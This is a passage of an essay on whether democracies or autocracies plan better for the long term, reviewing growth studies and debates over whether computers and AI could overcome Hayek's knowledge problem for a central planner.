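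Another reanalysis, Markus Eberhardt's *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, found a lasting benefit about half as large as the original estimate. Other researchers have confirmed the 20 per cent figure with a different method. All these estimates are positive, so they don't support the idea that poor countries must put off democracy to grow, though the benefit may well be modest.

Democracy may have slowed growth in more recent decades. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) found that more democratic countries grew more slowly between 2001 and 2019. Satellite measurements of light at night, a proxy for economic activity, showed the same pattern up to 2013. Narita estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in a country's democracy score lowers annual growth by 2.2 percentage points. He attributes much of this to populism and protectionism, which discouraged trade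 and investment.

Narita's estimates rely on historical facts such as how many European settlers died in each colony and whether a country inherited British law. He reports that his results hold when he allows some of these facts to affect growth in ways other than through democracy. The size of the effect is still hard to believe. The United States and China are three standard deviations apart on his scale, so their political differences alone would account for 6.6 percentage points of growth a year, when the average country grew by 3.8 per cent. He also finds that democracy slows the growth of carbon emissions, which is a long-term advantage, though slower economic growth probably explains part of this.

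Yean (2025), in *The Globalization Origins of Autocratic Rise*, also finds that autocracies have done better since 1990, especially in trade, but denies that autocracy is inherently superior. He argues that globalisation gave an advantage to governments that could sell abroad while consumption at home stayed weak. If so, the advantage depends on other countries being willing to buy.

Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025) concludes that democracies generally have no built-in advantage in growth, but that their growth is steadier. Steadiness matters for long-term plans because an economic collapse could force a government to stop halfway through a project such as a barrier that takes thirty years to build. Research cited by Millemaci and colleagues finds that autocracies are more likely to suffer severe and lasting collapses.

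### One-man rule and party rule

Most of these studies divide governments into democracies and autocracies, which may hide larger differences within each group. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, add a third category, *hybrid regimes*, which mix democratic and autocratic features. Using data from 1960 to 2024, they estimate that hybrid regimes have incomes about 20 per cent lower than either democracies or full autocracies. One reason may be that several powerful groups can each take what they want, while none has a large enough stake in the country to hold back, as Olson's bandit did. Hybrid regimes last almost fifteen years on average, and the income gap does not seem to be just a temporary effect of changing systems.

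*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) divides autocracies by how many people share power. In a *personalist* autocracy, such as Mobutu's Zaire or Saddam Hussein's Iraq, one person or a small circle decides. In an *institutionalised* one, such as Singapore, or Mexico under the party that ruled it for most of the twentieth century, a party, legislature or military command limits what the leader can do. The table shows average growth in 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, and how large an economy that started at 100 would be after fifty years at each rate.

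| Kind of government | Average growth a year | Size after fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 2.40% | 327 |
| Institutionalised autocracy | 2.31% | 313 |
| Personalist autocracy | 1.37% | 197 |

These averages do not show what caused the difference, so Blattman and colleagues also adapted Acemoglu and colleagues' method to follow countries as their kind of government changed. They tried seven combinations of measures of autocracy and personal rule. In three, personalist autocracies did significantly worse than both democracies and institutionalised autocracies, with national income about 1 per cent lower in the first year. The other four showed no significant difference. Institutionalised autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies in any of the seven.

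Three out of seven is limited evidence, and the measures of personal rule agree poorly with one another, even on whether Mao's China was personalist. But the study does support the narrower claim that wherever autocracies as a group grow more slowly, the personalist ones account for it. Knutsen also found that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies.

By the measures that show a penalty, personalist regimes also have some combination of less private investment, worse schooling, higher child mortality and more unrest. By the most direct measure of concentrated power, they have less private investment but not less public investment. Time inconsistency would predict this, since a ruler can order his officials to build but has to persuade everyone else to invest. Gehlbach told UChicago Harris (2025), his university's public policy school, that what matters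 most "isn't democracy per se, but whether a government can make credible commitments".

These findings weaken the case for putting a single person in charge, because the autocracies that kept up with democracies were those where other people could restrain the ruler. The findings are less of a problem for rule by a party or council, which can also be a single planner. But a country can lose these restraints and remain an autocracy. The data stop in 2010, and Blattman and colleagues note that Xi Jinping has since removed many of the checks within China's ruling party.

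### Elections and short-sightedness

If elections make politicians short-sighted, the effect should be strongest just before a vote. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2024) asked more than 1,500 elected politicians, surveyed over three years, to choose between short-term and long-term solutions to a local problem. They found no sign that the choice depended on how close the next election was.

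The politicians' beliefs about voters mattered much more. Those who thought voters focus on the short term made different choices from those who thought voters look further ahead. Politicians also responded to the short-run cost of a long-term solution. Elections might therefore influence politicians throughout a term rather than only at the end. Or some politicians may prefer quick results anyway and blame the voters. The survey is good evidence against a simple electoral calendar of the kind Nordhaus described, though choosing an option in a survey is easier than raising a real tax.

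Elections could also distort long-term investment even when governments are not corrupt and voters are patient and well informed. Callander and Raiha (2017), in *Durable Policy, Political Accountability, and Active Waste*, model repeated elections in which governments make investments that outlast them, such as bridges. In the model, governments invest too little and deliberately waste money on projects they never complete.

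A simpler example than theirs shows how such an incentive can arise. Suppose one party is better at building roads and its rival is better at building schools. Voters value a full road programme at 12 and a school programme at 5. If the first party finishes the roads in one term, only the schools are left to build, so voters elect its rival. If it builds half the roads, the other half is still worth 6, which is more than the schools, so voters keep it in office. Voters would have been better off with all the roads in the first term, but the party wins a second term by delaying half of them.

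An unelected ruler would not have this reason to delay, but removing accountability can cause other distortions. In *Inefficiencies in Local Infrastructure*, Bodere, Brancaccio and Kang (2026) studied drinking water systems in California and used house prices and residents' choices of where to live to estimate how much people value clean water. They found that weak accountability diverted investment away from the systems where it would have done the most good. Callander and Raiha's theory identifies a real danger but doesn't measure how large the waste is, and the California study shows that voters' influence can also improve an investment that lasts for decades.

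Ogami's *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* reviews experiments and other studies on when democracies neglect the future. Elections influence politicians, but so do the state of the economy, media coverage, party loyalties, how power is shared and whether people who lose from a policy are compensated. Voters' willingness to wait varies with their politics and circumstances, and interest groups respond to compensation and to signs that a government is committed to a policy. Many of these conditions can change while elections continue. For instance, a government that wants to move homes out of the path of floods can pay the owners enough that they stop opposing the move.

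### Existing autocrats and an ideal planner

A defender of the single planner could accept all this evidence but reply that none of these autocrats was the kind of planner he meant. Most had to satisfy generals or party bosses, many cared little about their people, and all faced rival states. Their average results cannot show what a wise, secure and well-informed planner would achieve.

A hypothetical example shows how good a method of choosing planners would have to be. Suppose an excellent ruler would deliver growth of 6 per cent a year, any other autocrat 1 per cent, and a democracy 2.4 per cent. Handing over power raises expected growth only if the chance of getting the excellent ruler is above 28 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, expected growth is 1.5 per cent. The country would also find it harder to remove a bad ruler. Bell's examinations and long apprenticeships are meant to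 improve these odds, but his defence of them needs evidence that they pick better rulers, which a description of the ideal ruler does not provide.

Someone who dismisses the record of ordinary autocrats as irrelevant to the ideal planner also can't cite Singapore's success or China's solar panels as evidence for him. A fair comparison would idealize the planner's rivals too, setting him beside a democracy with patient voters and honest parties rather than beside present-day Britain, which is late in replacing the Thames Barrier.

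Even a decade is a short period for judging long-term results, which could bias the comparison towards either democracies or autocracies. A project that produces benefits after forty years counts as a cost to the government that starts it and a benefit to the one in power later. South Korea, by then a democracy, ranked seventeenth for long-term benevolence between 2010 and 2019, but its economy owed part of its strength to Park's heavy industry drive. A ruler can also achieve a decade of fast growth by neglecting maintenance or polluting a river, and leave his successors to deal with the damage. The records used in most of these studies begin around 1960, so they contain few complete forty-year plans and none that lasted a century.

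## Whether artificial intelligence removes the knowledge problem

Defenders of central rule imagine a planner who is both wise and well informed, but few real autocrats have been either. Bell's examinations are meant to find wiser rulers, and some economists think that computers, and now artificial intelligence, could make rulers well informed.

### Planning by computer

In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), his long-delayed reply to Hayek, Oskar Lange argued that computers removed the knowledge problem. He had earlier proposed that a board adjust prices by trial and error. Now he would put the equations for the whole economy on a computer and have the answer "in less than a second". He saw the market as a slow computer that causes booms and slumps while prices adjust. An electronic computer can test and reject thousands of prices before anyone has to trade at them.

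Lange made a bolder claim, that a computer could guide long-term planning with prices no market had ever been able to supply. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions. People wanted television sets, for instance, only after someone had created a television industry. Lange therefore proposed that planners choose an aim, such as the fastest growth in national income, list the limits on what the country can do, and have a computer work out future *shadow prices*. A shadow price measures how much one more unit of something scarce would add to the aim. If another tonne of steel in 1990 would add £300 to national income, its shadow price is £300. But the computer would need data on the techniques and wants of 1990, which nobody had in 1967. Lange's own example counts against him, because a planner in 1920 would have had no reason to include televisions.

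Lange admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer. Paul Cockshott, the computer scientist who later wrote with Cottrell, was more optimistic. His *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990) takes as given the list of goods planners want. A computer then works out everything needed to make them, as in the Soviet calculation for steel and coal, but for millions of goods. This is feasible because each good uses only a few others directly. If 12 million goods each needed 100 others, one round of the calculation would take 1.2 billion multiplications, and a laptop could do twenty rounds in about a minute.

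The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that Cockshott's method handles only the easy part of planning. It adds up what a plan requires after somebody has chosen the plan, but planners also have to choose what to make and how to make it. Whether to make steel with coal or electricity, for instance, depends on who else needs the electricity.

Choosing the best plan takes far more computing. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) reports that with the best methods then known, the number of steps grew roughly as the number of goods to the power of 3.5. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan for 12 million goods, the Soviet total, in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners have to treat the same good in different places as different goods. A thousand places would make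 12 billion goods and multiply the time by 1,000³·⁵, or about 30 billion, so a single plan would take roughly a thousand years.

Shalizi's estimate is now out of date. *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time*, published in 2019 by Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song, gives a method whose number of steps grows roughly as the 2.37th power of the number of variables. On Shalizi's other assumptions, the plan would then take about five months. The result is theoretical, but practical methods have also improved quickly. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Shalizi wrote that the difficulties were "about scale, not principle".

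Fixed costs are a harder problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however few passengers it carries, so a planner must schedule the whole flight or none of it. Shalizi notes that no general method can find the best plan quickly when it involves many such choices. The factories in a big push have fixed costs too, so some of the investments that most need coordination are also among the hardest to plan by computer.

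Even computing a plan instantly would not refute Hayek's 1945 argument, because he granted that the problem would be one of pure logic if the planner had all the facts. Shalizi had to assume that planners had accurate facts and knew the relative value of goods, such as how many bed sheets a nappy was worth. He saw no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners.

### How AI could favour the centre

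Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* whether AI could bring the facts themselves to the centre. They imagine AI that can do all the mental work people do, and ask who should then own a company's assets.

Their simplest model has a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café. No contract can cover everything, so each person first decides how much effort to put in, and they bargain over the proceeds afterwards. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it alone. This gets her a larger share, which gives her more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes.

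Suppose some extra effort would add £60 to her café's earnings if she works with head office, but only £12 if she works alone. Her *local autonomy* is 12 ÷ 60, or 0.2. Under the model's bargaining rule, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is a sixth of the £60 plus half of the £12, so she gets 10 + 6 = £16 if she owns the café.

If head office owns both cafés, she loses the £6 because she can no longer run hers alone. But head office can now run the two together, which multiplies the value of her effort by a *coordination multiplier*. With a multiplier of 1.5, she gets £15 and has less reason to try than an owner would, while with a multiplier of 2 she gets £20 and has more. Her incentive matches an owner's at 1.6. Central ownership is therefore better when the cafés gain a lot from acting together and the managers can do little on their own.

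This changes if the manager cannot pass on what she knows about her customers. A café is then useless to head office without its own manager, so owning both cafés gives head office nothing extra to offer either manager. The manager gets £10 under central ownership and £16 as an owner, while head office has the same incentive to invest either way. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree with Hayek that whoever has the knowledge should be in charge, but their reason is that some effort would otherwise not be made, whereas Hayek worried that facts would go unused.

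AI restores the case for central ownership if it makes the knowledge transferable. Software can turn paper records into data, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns that no one had noticed, such as signs of fraud. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's head office, with data from every till, may now know more about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream than a local shopkeeper. Once head office can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the break-even multiplier of 1.6 applies again.

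AI can also give the manager expertise that only head office used to have, so that she can do more alone. At a local autonomy of 0.6, the break-even multiplier rises to 2.8.

Head office must also be able to process the information it receives. Suppose there are ten cafés with a local autonomy of 0.2, and head office can keep track of only five. Those five gain from coordination, but the managers of the other five get nothing in return for giving up their cafés. Central ownership is sure to be better if the multiplier is above (10 ÷ 5) × (1 + 11/9 × 0.2), or about 2.49. If AI lets head office keep track of all ten, that figure falls to about 1.24.

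| Cafés that head office can process, out of ten | Multiplier needed at local autonomy 0.2 | Multiplier needed at local autonomy 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.44 | 17.33 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.73 |

Central ownership may be better even below these figures, because it also gives head office more reason to invest.

The model concerns firms, and applying it directly to states would be a mistake. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the parties agree on who will own what before they start, and that they can measure the result in money because customers pay for it. A government that takes over every café in the country needs nobody's agreement, and it removes the competing cafés whose prices help show what a coffee is worth. The model also has only one round of effort and one division of the proceeds, so it does not cover a project such as a barrier that nobody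 will use until 2070.

They point to American retailing as early evidence. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". The four largest firms' share of retail sales has also risen, from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. The biscuit chain is good evidence that software can move decisions to head office. The market shares are weaker evidence, because cheap imports or lax competition policy could also have helped large chains, and a large chain can still leave many decisions to its shops.

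### What might keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could work against centralisation. One is that people may remain better at some tasks, such as reading a customer's face, handling rare cases or learning from a few examples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expected this advantage to shrink, and in some fields it has shrunk very fast. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But these proofs are weak evidence that AI can handle a manager's rare cases, because a manager, unlike a mathematician, often can't state the whole problem in writing.

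Decisions might also stay dispersed among machines. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act for itself, and a trading program next to the stock exchange can react sooner than one in another city. Against this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2025 studies in which one strong AI agent did better than a team of them. But contracts between AI agents, like contracts between people, would leave out some events, so an agent on the spot might still need the authority to deal with them.

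Law and custom may matter more than technology. Privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, competition authorities can block mergers, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot even if a machine would do better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect much more centralisation if AI keeps improving, but they accept that the shift may not be steady, since local decisions can be especially valuable in periods of turbulence and innovation. This exception is important for a long-term planner, who can expect several such periods in fifty years.

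### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Hayek's defenders reply that AI deals with only part of the problem. AI is most useful against two of the four claims about why a planner lacks knowledge: that knowledge is scattered, and that it goes out of date before anyone can report it. The defenders therefore rely mostly on the other two, that some knowledge is tacit and that some exists only because people compete.

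Chalmers uses both in *AI won't fix central planning* (2026), an essay for the Cosmos Institute. His example of tacit knowledge is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local businessman asks for more time to repay a loan. She reacts to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but could not list these cues. Chalmers concedes that engineers might train a system on recordings of such meetings, as they have trained cars to drive themselves. He answers that somebody would have to decide what to record, and the system could not learn from anything left out, such as the handshake.

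This objection is good against a system that works from a fixed form, but weaker against one that can watch, listen and ask its own questions. Chalmers also argues that AI does badly at complicated social reasoning. One reader replied on the Cosmos Institute site that predictions about what AI will fail at "have not had a great decade". A bank only needs a machine that predicts who will repay at least as well as its manager does, even if the machine doesn't perceive the meeting as the manager does. The bank can test this by comparing the machine's predictions with whether borrowers later repay. The test takes a year or two for a small loan, but decades for a judgement about which shipbuilder will still be reliable in 2060.

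*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, relies on several of Hayek's claims. It describes useful knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", citing a shopkeeper who keeps rearranging goods and prices as customers respond. The company accepts that AI can advance without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing is hidden. It argues that in most other work AI should be distributed as widely as the knowledge is, so each organisation should train its own models.

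Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells tools for customising models. Its products may also weaken its argument. A shopkeeper who trains a model on what she knows has put some of that knowledge into a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would say that her knowledge had become transferable. Whether it stays with her would depend on contracts and computer security, rather than on the nature of the knowledge. The company's better point is that her knowledge keeps changing, so a copy made in March may be out of date by June. Head office would need her to keep teaching the model, and she would have little reason to do so if head office had already taken her shop.

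### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Some knowledge may not exist for AI to collect until people act. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (*Journal of Institutional Economics*), Davidson (2024) borrows Kiesling's example of a can of sparkling water. Most people couldn't say what they would pay for one until they had to choose, perhaps at an airport with a free water fountain nearby or after a five-mile walk on a hot day. Davidson uses Boettke's distinction between information and knowledge to argue that AI can process information but not knowledge that arises only when someone acts. The article relies partly on the claim about tacit knowledge, but more heavily on the claim that people create knowledge by choosing and competing.

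The water example is weaker than it looks. A private or state shop with AI could vary its prices with the weather and see who buys, without asking anyone what they would pay. Customers would still have to make real choices with their own money, so Davidson is right that the planner needs a market for consumer goods. But Lange never proposed to abolish that market.

Davidson also argues that AI learns only from the past, while an entrepreneur looks to the future, and he cites a 2023 study in which language models failed to generalise beyond their training data. The new theorems have made this part of his case out of date, because their proofs could not have been copied from earlier texts. His argument is stronger when he says, as Mises had, that even a very large company needs outside prices to judge its own divisions. His historical example, however, supports the opposite view. During a downturn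 in 1924, General Motors discovered that it had no reliable figures on how many of its cars people were buying. It solved the problem by making dealers report their sales and by buying data on new registrations.

A new product is a stronger example than a can of water. Sony's surveys in the late 1970s suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, its co-founder, had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman in 1979 against his colleagues' advice. Chalmers argues that no amount of data on what people said they wanted would have revealed the demand, because the product itself partly created it. Lange had used almost the same reasoning about television sets to argue for planning.

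Both men are right that surveys can miss such demand, but this does not settle who should make the attempt. Morita ran Sony and could overrule his staff, much as a single planner could. Competition mattered because he needed no permission from anyone outside Sony, and an inventor he turned down could have gone to another company. It also mattered that a failure would have cost Sony's shareholders money without depriving the whole country of tape players. An AI planner could fund many such attempts, including some it expected to fail. The difficulty, as with Cottrell and Cockshott's innovation budget, is whether it would keep funding ideas it expected to fail.

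*AI, Central Planning, and Hayek’s Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) draws on all four claims and adds the problem of incentives. Zou accepts that AI strengthens the case for some planning by companies, governments and online platforms, as long as it takes place within a wider market. But he argues that a simulated price is not a market price, because nobody stands to gain or lose by it. He also expects people to mislead an AI planner and to meet its targets in ways that defeat their purpose. This last objection is the hardest to answer with better computing. AI would expose many crude lies by comparing a factory's report with its electricity use and satellite images, but it can't easily show how much more the factory could have made if its manager had wanted to.

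### A contest between simulated economies

Some researchers compare planners and markets by simulation because they cannot test both in the same country under identical conditions. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, simulated economies with 150 industries and 140 firms. In each one he compared a planner, a market, and an enhanced market with more protection against shortages. He scored the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and violations of rights.

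The planner won every time. In the first ten economies its average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the enhanced market. It also won in five further economies, in another hundred generated as a check, and in five cases where a program searched for conditions that would make the planner lose. In a simulated fuel crisis, 8 per cent of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78 per cent under the market.

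Fernández Salguero warns that his own design produced much of this result. He assigned 140 firms to 150 industries at random, and in a typical economy 61 industries had no firm. This is almost unavoidable, since the expected number of empty industries is 150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 59. No firm could move into an empty industry, however high the price rose, whereas the planner set a production target for every industry.

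Other choices helped the planner. Only the planner could use the table showing which industries supply which others. It received the local information that Hayek thought a centre could not collect, and its estimates of demand were off by only about 3 per cent. It had a rule for supplying essential goods first, while the markets had no equivalent, such as emergency stocks or rationing. Fernández Salguero also set the planner's rights violations at zero, so no test could reveal any.

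He concludes that the program works as intended but does not show that planning is superior. A programmer who let firms enter empty industries and gave the planner late and self-serving reports might well have got the opposite result. He proposes a fairer test in which both sides have the same technology, firms can enter and leave, and an independent team designs some of the conditions. Even then, somebody would have to decide how much of the local knowledge the planner could see, which is what Hayek and his critics disagree about.

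### Forecasts by people and machines

A long-term planner also has to predict events. In *The AI Calculation Debate*, Sunstein (2024) argues that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. Such outcomes depend on a vast number of causes and on how people influence one another. In his view, the problem is a lack of data rather than a weakness of AI, and no human could have predicted these outcomes either.

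His best evidence is a contest in which 160 teams used machine learning and years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict how those families would fare. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, a summary of his argument, the models did "only slightly better" than chance. The contest took place in 2017, long before today's AI, but a better model helps only if the data contain the information needed to make the prediction.

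Sunstein relies on an extreme form of the claim that knowledge is scattered, in which nobody could ever gather enough of it. He also draws on a 1964 essay in which Hayek argued that nobody can predict particular events in a sufficiently complex system. This is a strong argument against a planner who needs to know what will happen to each person, but many planners need only totals. A water company can estimate how much a city will drink without predicting what will happen to each resident. Sunstein accepts that AI may give accurate probability ranges even for complex systems, and that those ranges may narrow as AI improves, though not for every kind of question.

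AI now forecasts about as well as the best people on questions about the next few months. Forecasting tournaments concentrate on such questions because the organisers can't score a forecast until they know what happened. Tetlock and colleagues could score 25-year forecasts only because people had made them in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers will have to wait until 2051 to score today's AI on its forecasts for that year. They could instead train a system only on texts written before 2000 and ask it about 2025, although they would have trouble making sure that no later text had slipped in.

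AI would give a single planner an advantage in foresight only if the planner had better data or better models than anyone else. If everyone could buy good forecasts, a shipbuilder, an opposition party and a ministry could all put the same question to the same system.

### Whether people become harder to predict

The people and firms in a plan can use AI too, which may make them harder to plan for. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a "red queen" problem, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. AI lets the centre process more, but it also lets everyone else do more that the centre has to process.

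Their formula shows how this could happen. When head office could follow five of ten cafés, central ownership was certain to be better if the multiplier exceeded 2.49. Suppose AI lets head office follow ten cafés, but also helps local managers open ten more, for a total of twenty. The threshold falls only to 2.44, so head office has gained almost nothing. If there are forty cafés instead, the threshold rises to 4.84, and the case for central ownership is weaker than it was before AI.

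People can also use AI to anticipate the planner. A Soviet factory manager had to guess how much output to hide so that his future targets would stay low. With AI he could calculate the amount and test excuses against a model of the ministry. Chalmers makes the more general point that a plan changes the economy it describes. Inspectors would have AI as well, and nobody knows which side would gain more.

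AI might instead make people more alike. Acemoglu (2023) worries that a large share of humanity could get its information from the same model, run by one of a few companies. If every steelmaker asked the same system whether to build a furnace, their decisions would be easier to predict, especially for whoever owned the system. The steelmakers would also make the same mistakes, as Lutz feared French firms would if they all relied on one official forecast. Acemoglu still favours decentralisation, but he thinks the market by itself may concentrate information, so governments may need to regulate the AI industry.

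Over several decades, AI's largest effect may come from speeding up invention. Popper's argument about future discoveries also applies to an AI planner, which could not work out the content of its later discoveries without making them now. If AI produces a century's worth of inventions in twenty years, more of what matters in 2070 will depend on things nobody knows today. This would affect forecasts of industry and weapons much more than forecasts of the tides at Woolwich.

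A singleton could try to escape the knowledge problem by keeping the most capable AI for itself. Its subjects would then be easier to predict, because they could invent less and would have no equally good system for outguessing it. But the singleton would also lose whatever they might have discovered, and nobody outside it could check its forecasts.
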